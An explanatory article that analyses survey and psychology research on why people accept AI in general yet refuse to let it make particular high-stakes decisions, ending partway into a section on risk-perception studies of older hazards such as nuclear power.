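# Why People Accept AI in General but Distrust Particular AI Decisions

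## What does it mean to accept AI but not trust its decisions?

Public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) often depend on whether people are judging the technology in general or a decision it would make about a particular person. Someone may ask a chatbot what could be causing a pain in their side, find the answer useful, and still refuse to let a hospital's software decide whether to operate. People raise similar objections to machines deciding whether to grant parole or launch a missile. Psychologists, engineers and political scientists have offered explanations, some of which began as theories about older hazards such as nuclear power.

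*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found mixed sentiment that may lean towards concern, with support varying widely by task. Accepting AI in general therefore does not mean being enthusiastic about it, and the people who accept it may not be the same people who distrust its particular decisions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2025) found that 63% of Americans who look up health questions online consider AI-generated health information at least somewhat reliable, while 49% of all respondents were uncomfortable with health care providers using AI tools rather than their experience alone. Only 79% of respondents said they were likely to search online, so the 63% comes to about half the sample. In principle, that half could consist of entirely different people from the 49% who were uncomfortable.

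### Acceptance, trust, reliance and perceived risk

Acceptance means approving or tolerating the use of a technology in society. It is largely a view about what other people and institutions should be allowed to do. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) asked 48,340 people in 47 countries how far they accept or approve of the use of AI, and 72% said at least "moderately".

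Trusting AI goes further than accepting it, because it means being willing to be vulnerable to a system or its operator in the expectation that it will do well. Only 46% of the same respondents were willing to trust AI, while 54% were unwilling or ambivalent. Since 72% accepted the use of AI, at least 26% must have accepted it without being willing to trust it. Still, people who trust AI more also tend to accept it more. Gillespie and colleagues report a correlation of .70 between the two attitudes (1 would be a perfect match), so differences in trust account for about half of the variation in acceptance.

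Researchers disagree about what trust is. The definition above comes from a 1995 management paper by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which defines trust as a willingness. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of how people work with automatic systems, instead defines it as an attitude, a feeling based on beliefs that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. *Trust Us*, by Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, connects the two definitions through perceived risk, which is how risky people judge something to be rather than how often it is measured to cause harm. In their model, a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk, and this determines whether they are willing to rely on the system. Their example is a driver who praises the navigation system's ability to avoid rush-hour traffic but still takes the usual road.

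The model fits the hospital case. A patient could think equally well of the chatbot and the surgical software but be willing to depend only on the chatbot, because a wrong operation may kill them, while a wrong guess about a stomach ache may cause only an evening of worry.

High stakes alone cannot explain why a patient would prefer a surgeon to software, though. Suppose the software errs with probability *p*, the surgeon errs with probability *q*, and an error by either does harm *L*. The expected harm is *pL* with the software and *qL* with the surgeon, so the software is safer whenever *p* is smaller than *q*. Raising the stakes increases *L*, which makes the choice matter more but doesn't change which option is safer. A patient who prefers the surgeon must therefore doubt that *p* is smaller than *q* or care about something besides expected harm.

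Reliance is acting on what a system says, whatever one reports feeling about it. Lee and See keep it firmly apart from trust, which in their account guides reliance without determining it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems without much trust. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, although trust in AI at work was no higher than trust in AI generally. (Gillespie and colleagues themselves use "reliance" for a stated willingness to rely, which in the vocabulary used here belongs under trust.)

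Acceptance, trust, reliance and perceived risk can each occur without the others. A voter may accept hospitals using diagnostic software and think it fairly safe, but never use it and not want it to diagnose them. A clerk on a deadline may rely on a machine translation while thinking the program harmless, unreliable and a waste of the firm's money. Trust without acceptance is rarer but coherent. A lawyer might trust a parole algorithm to decide their own release but believe that courts should not use one. A person who finds driverless lorries frightening, opposes them and avoids them perceives a risk without accepting, trusting or relying on them.

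### Informing, recommending and having the final say

Lee and See define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. That range is too wide for a single attitude. The power a person keeps matters most for understanding refusals. AI informs when it supplies material to someone who then decides, as when a hospital program outlines a tumour on a scan for the surgeon. It recommends when it names an option that someone must approve, such as an operation. It has the final say when its output settles the decision without anyone's approval, as when a program puts patients on the surgical list, or takes them off it, without a doctor's signature.

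People who have the authority to overrule a system do not always exercise it. Lee and See recount how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The crew could have overruled the system at any point, but they relied on it completely.

Survey questions often don't specify whether AI or a person makes the final decision, or they only imply it. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one use of AI to judge, and described healthcare AI as a tool for informing decisions about diagnosis and treatment. More people were willing to trust it (52%) than were willing to trust AI in general (45%). We can't infer from this whether people would trust software with the final say, but it does show that people can be more willing to trust AI when asked about a specific medical use. The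 Annenberg Public Policy Center question also leaves the doctor in charge, yet about half the respondents were uneasy, so some people object to AI even when it doesn't have the final say.

### General attitudes and specific acts

Part of the gap may not require a theory of risk to explain. By the 1970s, social psychologists had grown pessimistic about whether attitudes predict behaviour. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977) reviewed the research in *Attitude-Behavior Relations* and argued that much of the problem came from comparing attitudes with behaviours that did not match them. They proposed that every attitude and every act has an action, a target, a context and a time. Attitudes predict behaviour strongly only when the two correspond closely in at least the action and the target. Psychologists now call this the compatibility principle.

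The hospital example fails the test on every count:

| Element | "Do you accept the use of AI?" | "Will you let this software decide on your operation?" |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Approving of a use | Handing over a decision |
| Target | A whole class of technology | One program |
| Context | Society at large | A surgical ward, as the patient |
| Time | Nowadays | Next week |

Timing can matter even over short periods. The share of Americans open to AI as part of their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in a later poll, according to *Polls show most Americans still prefer providers to AI for health advice*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. A patient's attitude recorded in 2024 may therefore be out of date by the day of their operation.

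The principle also suggests that a general attitude should predict broad habits better than single choices. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of .48 between trust in AI and use of AI, both general measures, which is at least respectable. To predict whether a patient will let a particular program decide on a particular operation, a researcher should ask about that specific decision.

The compatibility principle therefore implies that people's answers about "AI" in general will only weakly predict what they do with a particular system, and that more specific questions will predict it better. The principle concerns how attitudes relate to behavior, whereas much of the evidence for the gap compares one survey answer with another. The same reasoning applies, though, because there is little reason to expect two answers to agree when they concern different actions and targets.

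The principle does not explain why people would trust specific AI decisions less than AI in general. A weak correlation means that people's general answers are a poor guide to their specific ones, but the specific answers need not be lower. If every respondent in a survey rated the surgical software exactly 20 points below AI in general, the correlation would be perfect despite the large gap. A mismatch of questions could just as easily produce people who dislike AI as a social force but willingly let a particular program make a particular decision. If people who accept AI in general but refuse particular decisions are more common than the reverse, something other than the mismatch must explain the difference.

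### The precedent of wind power

Wind power is an older example of broad approval alongside particular refusals. About 80% of the British public supported wind energy in surveys, yet only a quarter of contracted wind capacity ever came into service. Bell, Gray and Haggett (2005), in *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions*, thought that commentators had been too quick to blame "Nimbys" (for "not in my backyard"), who support wind turbines but not near their own homes. They distinguished a social gap, between support in polls and success in planning, which can exist even if no individual is inconsistent, from an individual gap, in which the same person favours wind power but opposes a local wind farm.

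That is clearest in the explanation Bell and colleagues call the democratic deficit, where most people want the wind farm but a minority stops it. Developers typically choose a site, announce it and then defend it, so the public's only role is to criticise. Opponents have good reason to write a letter because they want to protect their view. Supporters don't take part, since a letter from any one of them would contribute very little to a global good. In a consultation on a wind farm at Carno in Wales, 47 people objected and 40 were in favour. A few months later, a survey of residents a few miles away found that 74% supported an existing wind farm and 23% opposed it. Bell and colleagues treat this example cautiously, because Carno got its permission anyway and opposition tends to fade once turbines are up.

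Applied to AI, a democratic deficit would mean that most of a representative sample is content for software to make the particular decision, but an organised group, perhaps a professional body, blocks its use. This could explain why a popular system goes unused, but not why most of a random sample in a poll refuses to give AI the final say, because no minority controls the answers to a poll. Conversely, a hospital can buy software without holding anything like a planning inquiry, so patients may be subject to decisions that most of them would have voted against.

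Another explanation is qualified support, the idea that most supporters of wind energy always had conditions in mind, such as limits on noise or harm to birds and landscape, but pollsters never asked about them. On this view, someone who opposes a badly placed wind farm is applying those conditions, and seems to have changed their mind only because the original question left them out. Similarly, someone might approve of medical software provided that it has a good record, a doctor signs off and patients can appeal. This explanation predicts that the gap will shrink when the question states that the conditions hold, and that people will apply the same conditions to a stranger's operation as to their own.

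Self-interest is the Nimby explanation in the strict sense, and the only one of the three that depends on an individual gap. Bell and colleagues describe it as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Everyone gains if the country builds wind farms, but each district's turbines add almost nothing to the total and may spoil someone's favourite walk, so each district hopes the others will build them. A self-interested patient would likewise want software to read everyone else's scans, to shorten the wait, and a senior consultant to read their own.

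The analogy with wind farms is weaker than it looks, because a wind farm spreads its benefits widely and concentrates its burdens on the people nearby, whereas a patient who gets a better diagnosis keeps most of the benefit. Self-interest explains objections to military uses even less well. Few people who object to a machine choosing targets abroad expect to be targets themselves, so an equally strong objection to that use cannot come from a wish to protect themselves.

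Drawing on later evidence, Bell, Gray and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Re-visiting the 'Social Gap'* that qualified supporters are numerous and true Nimbys are probably rare, though few studies could have told the two apart. They added the "place-protector", who defends one valued place without a selfish motive or a general rule, much as a patient might want to keep a particular doctor. They suggested distinguishing place-protectors from qualified supporters by whether a person judges a distant project by the same standard as a similar local one. They also separated what the public thinks from who has the power to act on it, which their earlier account had treated as one question.

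The size of the wind gap depended on the measure. Between 2004 and 2010, planners approved more than half of the onshore applications they decided, but developers built only 201 projects against 854 applications. Some of the rest may have been built later. Aitken (2010) criticized scholars for repeatedly citing high support for wind power without asking who had paid for the polls, how the samples were drawn or how the questions were worded. Any measured gap in attitudes to AI would likewise depend on the measure chosen and on how the polls were funded and conducted.

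### What a further theory would have to add

Qualified support is the most serious rival to any special psychology of AI risk, partly because it treats people as consistent. But it is too easy to apply, because after any refusal an analyst can name a condition that the system must have failed to meet. The explanation is informative only if researchers state the conditions first and then check whether meeting them changes people's answers. Even if it passes that test, it doesn't explain why people set those conditions and not others. The demand for a low error rate is easy to understand, but researchers would still need to explain why people want a human to make the decision even where the human errs more often.

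In a fair test, researchers would ask about one program making one decision, so that the action, target, context and time stay fixed. They would tell respondents that the software errs less often than the surgeon and that patients can appeal, check that respondents believe this, and ask about a stranger's operation as well as their own. If the refusals then disappeared, little would be left to explain. If they persisted, and were more common for some decisions than for others with the same expected harm, the reason might be dread, a lack of control or a lack of choice. Each of these explanations has to account for something that mismatched questions and unmet conditions do not.

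## How large is the gap in opinion surveys?

In the summer of 2026, most American adults had used AI, but few wanted it to have the final say on life-changing decisions. The National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by Rutgers University researchers, surveyed 5,154 US adults online between 5 July and 1 August. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. The researchers also asked about five decisions: who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, and who goes first for a medical procedure. For each decision, fewer than one in ten respondents would give an unsupervised AI the final say, and between 45% and 54% thought AI should play no part.

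Many people must have used AI and also reject it for these decisions. If 72% of adults have used AI and fewer than 10% would give it the final say on parole, then more than 62% have used AI but did not choose to give it that power, though some may have been unsure. The 72% who have used AI and the 45% who want none of it in the least opposed of the five decisions add up to 117%, so at least 17% of adults must be in both groups.

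Using AI is weak evidence of approving of it, though. Nearly a third of employed respondents said their job requires it, and 48% of daily users are worried about it. Only 46% of respondents expressed confidence in AI, and 59% wanted strict regulation. The share expressing confidence barely changed after late 2024, while use rose. If we measure the gap from confidence instead of use, it falls from more than 62 percentage points to more than 36.

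### Letting people choose both

The answers change a lot when people can choose to have AI and a human work together. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 US adults from 19 to 23 March, asked what people would want if "it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely solely on the AI, 14% would rely solely on a human, and 81% wanted both.

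Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thought that this wish for a human second opinion reflected a lack of trust in AI. It may, but someone who cares only about accuracy could also ask for both. Suppose the AI misses 5 tumours in every 100, a radiologist misses 10, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can call the patient back for more tests, together they miss only one tumour in 200 (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005). There would also be more false alarms, and in practice the gain would be smaller, because a faint tumour is hard for anyone to see. The pollsters told respondents only that the AI was more accurate than a human, not that it was more accurate than a human and an AI working together. The 14% who wanted only a human are better evidence of distrust, since they chose the reader they had just been told was less accurate.

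The pollsters also left open who would settle a disagreement between the AI and the human, so the 81% doesn't tell us who should have the final say. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, did spell this out. They collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023. One question asked patients to suppose that an AI was about as accurate as doctors, and to pick the arrangement they would prefer for a diagnosis. Nearly three quarters (72.9%) wanted doctors and AI to work together and the doctors to make the final decision. Only 4.4% wanted the AI to diagnose alone, and a further 2.5% wanted it to work with doctors but have the final say. (In their abstract, Busch and colleagues write that patients preferred doctors to lead even at some cost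 in accuracy, but this question assumed equal accuracy, so it can't show that.)

Earlier in the same questionnaire, the patients had seemed far more willing to let AI decide. 42.9% agreed that they would trust a highly accurate AI to "make a vital decision for me", and 29.9% disagreed. Support for giving AI the final say therefore fell from 43% to 7% once patients could choose a shared arrangement. Some of the fall may have occurred because the earlier statement promised high accuracy and because people tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them. But the two answers don't contradict each other, since a patient can trust AI to make a decision and still prefer a shared arrangement.

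A survey in Switzerland found a similar pattern. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 people in January and February 2022, and about as many again in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable each of seven decisions would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". In 2023, 32% of the answers were "rather" or "definitely" acceptable. Respondents then chose the best way to make each decision. AI alone got 7% of the choices, and AI deciding with a person who always checks and can intervene got 26%. Together these make 33%, close to the 32% of answers that accepted an AI decision, which suggests that many people who accept an AI decision are picturing someone checking it.

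These surveys agree closely about AI acting alone, even though they cover different countries, years and decisions:

| Survey | Decision | AI alone | AI and people together | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, 2026 | Hiring | Under 10% | 34% | 45–54% |
| Rutgers, 2026 | Parole | Under 10% | 26% | 45–54% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Reading scans, if AI is more accurate | 3% | 81% | 14% |
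| Busch and colleagues, 2023 | Diagnosis, if AI is equally accurate | 4% | 89% | 7% |
| Baumann and colleagues, 2023 | Average of seven decisions | 7% | 67% | 26% |

Support for AI alone never reaches 10%. Opposition to any use of AI varies much more, from 7% to about half. Country and year can't explain the whole range, since the Rutgers and Quinnipiac researchers both surveyed Americans in 2026. One possible reason is that the Quinnipiac pollsters guaranteed the AI's accuracy. Another is that a scan is for the patient's benefit, whereas a lender or parole board decides whether to give someone what they want. Neither team varied one of these features while holding the other fixed, so we can't tell from the polls which matters more.

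### Higher stakes, with exceptions

Support usually falls as the stakes rise. Of the seven decisions in the Swiss study, people found AI most acceptable for detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums, and least acceptable for releasing prisoners, ending a patient's therapy and choosing job applicants to interview. About 40% of respondents found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news, but only about 3% would accept it ending therapy without human oversight.

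The hospital patients made similar distinctions. About 89% would accept some use of AI for minor illnesses such as a cold, 61% for moderately severe ones such as appendicitis, and 34% for severe ones such as cancer. Half of patients in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26% of those in very poor health, although the latter group was small, at about 200 people. Busch and colleagues suggest that people grow more cautious as AI becomes more likely to affect their own care. They also note that serious illness can bring depression and bad experiences of hospitals, either of which might make someone view new technology less favorably.

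People are also more likely to want to be told about AI use when the stakes are higher. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 1,737 US adults whether a healthcare provider should tell them when it uses AI. The share answering yes was 56% for scheduling an appointment, 64% for ordering prescription refills, 72% for taking notes and 81% for making a diagnosis. These figures don't measure refusal, since a patient can want to know about the software without objecting to it.

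Hiring doesn't fit the pattern. Rejecting the wrong CV can lose someone an interview, whereas a wrong diagnosis can kill, yet the Swiss respondents accepted AI more readily for diagnosis than for hiring. Gillespie and colleagues found the same order in their 47 countries, where 42% were willing to trust AI that informs hiring and promotion, ten points fewer than for healthcare. An AI boss is an even clearer exception. In the Quinnipiac poll, 80% of Americans were unwilling to take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule, although a bad schedule is not usually dangerous. Baumann and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted algorithms less with subjective tasks, which might explain the lower acceptance for hiring.

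The answer options offered can also affect support for AI more than the stakes do. When Quinnipiac pollsters asked whether people supported or opposed the military using AI to select targets, 36% supported it and 51% opposed it. That level of support is twelve times the share who, in the same poll, would rely solely on a superior AI to read a scan. A likelier explanation than greater comfort with military AI is that the targeting question had no "both" option and left open whether an officer would approve each target, so supporters could assume whatever safeguards they wanted.

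Objections to quite different uses of AI also tend to come from the same people. CBS News' *Poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do* (2026) draws on a YouGov survey of 2,500 US adults from 16 to 19 March. Respondents who wouldn't want AI handling their finances or driving their taxi were also more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it for analysis. Part of each refusal may therefore come from a general wariness of AI rather than from the details of the particular decision.

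### Measuring the general attitude

General acceptance of AI is at least as hard to measure as trust in particular decisions. In the Melbourne figures, which Gillespie and colleagues collected between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 72% of people accepted AI and 46% trusted it, an apparent gap of 26 points. But the researchers treated the middle of the two scales differently. They counted people who accepted AI "moderately" as accepting it, but did not count people who were "neither willing nor unwilling" to trust it as trusting it. Only 33% accepted AI "highly" or "completely", and on that stricter count trust is 13 points higher than acceptance. If we keep the 72% and add the neutral 19% to the trusting group, the gap shrinks to 7 points.

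The Melbourne data show that the gap can be just as large where people are more favourable to AI. In advanced economies, 65% accepted AI and 39% were willing to trust it, a gap of 26 points. In emerging economies, 84% accepted it and 57% were willing to trust it, a gap of 27 points.

A middle option has an even larger effect on whether people call AI harmful. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on research with Bentley University, found that 39% of Americans thought AI does more harm than good, 9% thought it does more good than harm, and 52% thought it does equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives without offering a middle option, and 55% said AI does more harm while 34% said it does more good. Polls from 2026 can therefore be cited to show either that a majority of Americans think AI is harmful or that only a minority do.

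Both polls nevertheless show that opinion of AI became less favorable in 2026. The share of people who saw more harm than good in AI rose in a year from 31% to 39% in the Gallup research and from 44% to 55% in the Quinnipiac polls. The change was largest among adults under 30, for whom Gallup's figure rose from 36% to 47%. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

Between 2023 and 2026, Americans came to think better of AI's abilities at three fairly consequential tasks, but not of AI in general. The share who thought AI worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, and more people now thought AI about as good as a person at these tasks. Opinion on hiring recommendations did not change, and Americans still rated AI worse than people overall on every task that Gallup asked about in both years.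 The share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023 and 39% in 2026, because a rise in 2026 reversed an earlier fall.

People in Switzerland became less willing to let AI make decisions between early 2022 and the summer of 2023. Answers of "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, averaged over the seven decisions, and the share of answers preferring that humans alone decide rose from 18% to 26%. The fall in acceptance was statistically significant for either four or five of the seven decisions (Baumann and colleagues give both counts). ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, and news coverage of AI surged. ChatGPT may have contributed to the change, but a comparison of two dates can't separate its effect from anything else that happened in those 17 months. The Swiss results also don't show that the gap grew, since general attitudes toward AI may have worsened just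 as much.

### When the gap reverses

Some people are warmer towards a particular use of AI than towards AI in general. Sobolev and Sleboda (2025), in *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT*, analysed two 2024 surveys of a nationally representative American panel. In the first, with 10,035 respondents, only 15.1% trusted AI to give a health diagnosis as much as a human expert or more. (The figure is 17% in Society for Risk Analysis' *Study Finds Most People Trust Doctors More than AI* (2025), a press release for a conference talk on the research.) From the second, they analysed 713 people who had also answered the first. After reading about an algorithm that finds precancerous changes in images of the cervix, these people were more excited than afraid, averaging 3.32 for excitement and 2.54 for fear on a scale from 1 to 5.

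Sobolev was surprised by the difference and concluded that learning about real examples can help to build trust. The data are too thin for that, because the two surveys differed in much more than whether they named a tool:

- The first question asked people to compare AI with a human expert. The description of the cervical tool didn't mention doctors at all.
- The description, which the researchers based on a science news report, called the algorithm accurate and said it could "revolutionize" screening. The first question promised nothing.
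- A diagnosis is about a particular patient, whereas the second survey asked about a "development". Over a third of its respondents were men, most of whom will never need the test.

Trust in the cervical tool averaged 3.18 out of 5, just above the midpoint. Someone could rate the tool 4 and still trust a gynaecologist more. General trust in medical AI only weakly predicted trust in the tool, as the compatibility principle would suggest.

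The hospital survey has better examples because the same patients answered closely related questions. While 57.6% were positive about AI in medicine, 71.4% said they would rather go to a clinic or practice that uses it. Busch and colleagues suggest that patients may take AI as a sign of a modern hospital. The answers about cancer are even harder to explain by a fixed attitude toward AI. Only 34% accepted AI for severe diseases, with cancer given as an example, but 54.6% were positive about "certified" software diagnosing cancer, and 67.9% liked the idea of certified software giving doctors a second opinion. The disease was the same, so the certificate and the doctor's involvement are the obvious possible explanations for the difference, although the questions also used different answer scales.

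The Quinnipiac results also show a reversal, which the pollsters don't discuss. Americans were split on AI in health care, with 45% expecting it to do more harm than good and 43% expecting the opposite. But 84% would want AI to read their scans, alone or with a human, if it were proven more accurate. So at least 29% of adults must expect AI to do more harm than good in health care but would still want it to read their own scans if it were proven more accurate.

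In these reversals, respondents had some assurance about the AI, such as a certificate or proven accuracy, or could keep a doctor involved, and often both. The Rutgers respondents had no such assurance, and most of them refused to give AI the final say. A team from the University of Michigan and Michigan State University began to separate the effects of these features in a study of 3,000 US adults, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (2026). Accuracy outweighed every other feature the team tested, as Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports, while the presence of a clinician made people 18.4% more likely to choose an AI-assisted visit. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration also helped. These results support the idea that many people have conditions for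 accepting AI and respond when a system meets them. They fit less well with the idea that people who ask for a doctor don't care how well the software works.

### Limits of the samples

The Quinnipiac pollsters dialled random telephone numbers, and Sobolev and Sleboda's data came from a probability-based panel. In a probability sample, each person has a known chance of selection, which lets pollsters calculate a margin of error (plus or minus 3.3 points for Quinnipiac). The Rutgers researchers used an online sample that a market research company filled by quota for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and then reweighted it to match the population. Reweighting can correct for having too few pensioners in a sample, but not for the bias that results if those pensioners like computers more than most pensioners do.

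The Rutgers figures for AI use are consistent with one other survey but much higher than another. In the Quinnipiac poll, 27% of Americans volunteered that they had never used AI tools, which fits the Rutgers estimate that 72% had used one. But for late 2024 the Rutgers estimate was 50%, while only 24.3% of Sobolev and Sleboda's respondents that year had used programs such as ChatGPT. Different survey dates and definitions of an AI tool may explain part of the difference. If online samples do attract too many AI users, support for giving AI the final say is probably even lower than the Rutgers survey suggests, since users tend to trust AI more. In Sobolev and Sleboda's data, people who used such programs had 90% higher odds of trusting an AI diagnosis at least as much as an expert's.

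The hospital survey is the largest of the medical ones and the least representative. Staff handed out forms or left them in waiting rooms, about half of them in radiology departments, and patients decided whether to fill them in. Busch and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.22, which means that roughly 22% of the variation in answers was between hospitals rather than between patients at the same hospital. With an average of 187 patients per hospital, the usual correction is to divide the sample size by 1 + (187 − 1) × 0.22, or about 42. The 13,806 patients therefore give an average roughly as precise as 330 patients drawn at random would, with a margin of error of around 5 points. The fall from 43% to 7% is much too large for this imprecision to explain. Self-selection could still have distorted both figures, but it can't easily account for the difference between them, because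 largely the same patients answered both questions.

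## Why do some risks feel worse than others of the same size?

People often fear one hazard much more than another that is about as likely to harm them. Nuclear power and medical X-rays both expose people to radiation, and *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) put their risks at a similar level. Yet people dreaded nuclear power more than almost any other technology and often underestimated the danger of X-rays. The three psychologists helped to develop the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on several scales and look for the dimensions behind the ratings. The idea that dread or a lack of control or choice could make people refuse particular AI decisions comes from this research, so it matters how well those explanations work for older hazards.

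### Starr's estimate from accident records

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to work out which risks the public accepts by studying people's behaviour and society's past choices, without asking anyone. The preferences that such evidence suggests are called revealed preferences. If a country has lived for years with a certain death rate from flying, that rate might show roughly how much risk people will accept for the benefits of flying. The method assumes that accident records contain consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind them last long enough to predict future choices.

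*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) retraced Starr's calculation. Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit for various activities, then plotted one against the other, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. Voluntariness is the degree to which people exposed to a risk chose it. On both curves, risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of benefit (*R* ∝ *B*³), so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The voluntary curve lay about three orders of magnitude above the involuntary one, so Starr concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.

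The estimate depends on very few data points. The involuntary curve had only four: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Since nobody benefits from an earthquake, Starr had to place natural hazards arbitrarily on the benefit axis. Otway and Cohen left that point out and fitted new curves to the rest of the original data. In these curves, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary ones.

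Curves with such different exponents cross, so no single ratio can describe the distance between them. The ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk falls by a factor of about 18 (2 to the power 4.2) every time the benefit doubles. A ratio of 1,000 would fall to about 3 if the benefit quadrupled. Otway and Cohen didn't trust their own curves much either, because moving a single point could change them a great deal.

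Starr's points could easily have been somewhere else, because their positions depend on how he estimated benefits. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen showed that starting from the utility companies' output instead gives about $100. Under a third-power law, a tenfold change in benefit is equivalent to a thousandfold change in risk, so at $100 electricity would fall among the voluntary risks on Starr's own curves.

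The division into voluntary and involuntary activities is also questionable. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, asked 75 Americans to rate hazards from 1 (voluntary) to 7 (involuntary). Starr had counted motor vehicles and commercial aviation among his four involuntary risks, but their average ratings were 3.04 and 2.88, on the voluntary side of the scale.

Even perfect accident records would not show which risks people find acceptable. People act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the recorded one, and for other reasons too. Starr noticed that Americans travelled more by car as driving became safer, until the risk levelled off near the risk of dying from disease. He took this level as society's judgement of what was acceptable. But disposable income grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so perhaps more people could afford a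 car.

Starr had attached caveats to these results, but later readers often dropped them. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure are important to whether people accept a risk, but they objected to putting a number on their effect. The figure of 1,000 shouldn't be used to predict how much safer an imposed technology must be than a chosen one.

### Asking people directly

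An alternative was to study expressed preferences, meaning what people say they would accept when asked. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked 76 people in Oregon from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, how much risk they would accept from 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power.

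One group of participants judged the risk of dying from each item, while another judged its benefit to society. Each person gave the lowest item on their list a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 20 meant they judged an item twice as risky, or twice as beneficial, as the lowest one. The researchers told the risk group to ignore benefits and the benefit group to ignore risks.

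Then everyone considered whether each item was too risky, acceptable, or safer than it needed to be. "Acceptable" meant that any further gain in safety would not be worth what it cost. Anyone who thought an item too risky filled in how many times safer it would have to be, and anyone who thought it safer than necessary filled in how many times riskier it could be. The researchers turned these answers into a safety factor. An item that must be four times safer has a factor of 4, an acceptable item has a factor of 1, and an item that could be four times riskier has a factor of ¼. They calculated acceptable risk, the level at which people say no further safety action is needed, as follows:

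**acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ safety factor**

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the whole procedure online in August 2013. The people who judged risk rated motor vehicles 50 on average and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, which makes the acceptable risk 50 ÷ 7.9, or about 6.3. No item on the list had a perceived risk below 17, so driving would have to seem less risky than food colouring to satisfy these respondents. They were thinking of cars with human drivers, so a demand for very safe driverless cars is not by itself evidence of a special distrust of machines.

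The formula can give strange results. About two thirds of the judgements in 2013 were that an item was fine as it was, which makes its acceptable risk equal to its perceived risk. Handguns had the highest perceived risk (77) but a safety factor of only 1.1, so they also had the highest acceptable risk. The acceptable risk for vaccinations was 12.2, but it would be odd to conclude that Americans will put up with far more danger from handguns. A factor near 1 can also hide disagreement, because the researchers averaged the factors by multiplying them. If one person wants handguns four times safer and another would let them be four times riskier, the average factor is 1.

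Some of the 2013 factors are hard to believe. Respondents apparently wanted skiing to be 12 times safer and smoking to stay as risky as it was. The people who had judged benefits gave similarly strange answers, so a few careless participants can't easily explain them. There may be an error in the data. In 1978 people had demanded larger safety improvements for hazards they thought riskier, with a correlation of .75 in one group and .66 in the other. In 2013 the correlations were .25 and .19, neither statistically significant. Errors in the factors could have caused some of that decline.

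Benefits made less difference than Starr's cubic law suggests. In 1978 the acceptable risk was somewhat higher for more beneficial items, with correlations of .42 and .31, but in 2013 this relationship had disappeared too. The two studies' results were much more similar for the simpler judgements. Rankings of the 30 items correlated at .83 for risk and .91 for benefit, although the studies were 35 years apart and the later participants were online workers paid $3 for about 90 minutes.

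### Nine scales and two factors

In the last part of the study, participants rated every item on nine seven-point scales, each for a different feature of the risk. The voluntariness scale was about whether "people" take on the risk by choice. The control scale, which measured what psychologists call perceived control, was about whether "you" could avoid death or serious injury through your own skill or diligence.

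The nine scales overlap. Risks unfamiliar to scientists are usually also unfamiliar to the people exposed to them, so the two ratings rise and fall together across hazards. Factor analysis finds groups of scales that behave like this and summarises each group as one underlying dimension, or factor, just as a school might combine marks in algebra and geometry into a single mark for mathematics. The correlation between a scale and a factor is the scale's loading on that factor. A loading near 1 or −1 means the factor captures almost everything about the scale, and one near 0 means it captures almost nothing.

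Two factors accounted for about 80% of the variation in the nine average ratings in 1978, and for 84% in 2013. Researchers now call them unknown risk, for hazards that are new, delayed or poorly understood, and dread risk, for hazards that people link with gut fear, catastrophe and death. These are the loadings that Fox-Glassman and Weber give for the two studies:

| Scale (1 to 7) | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
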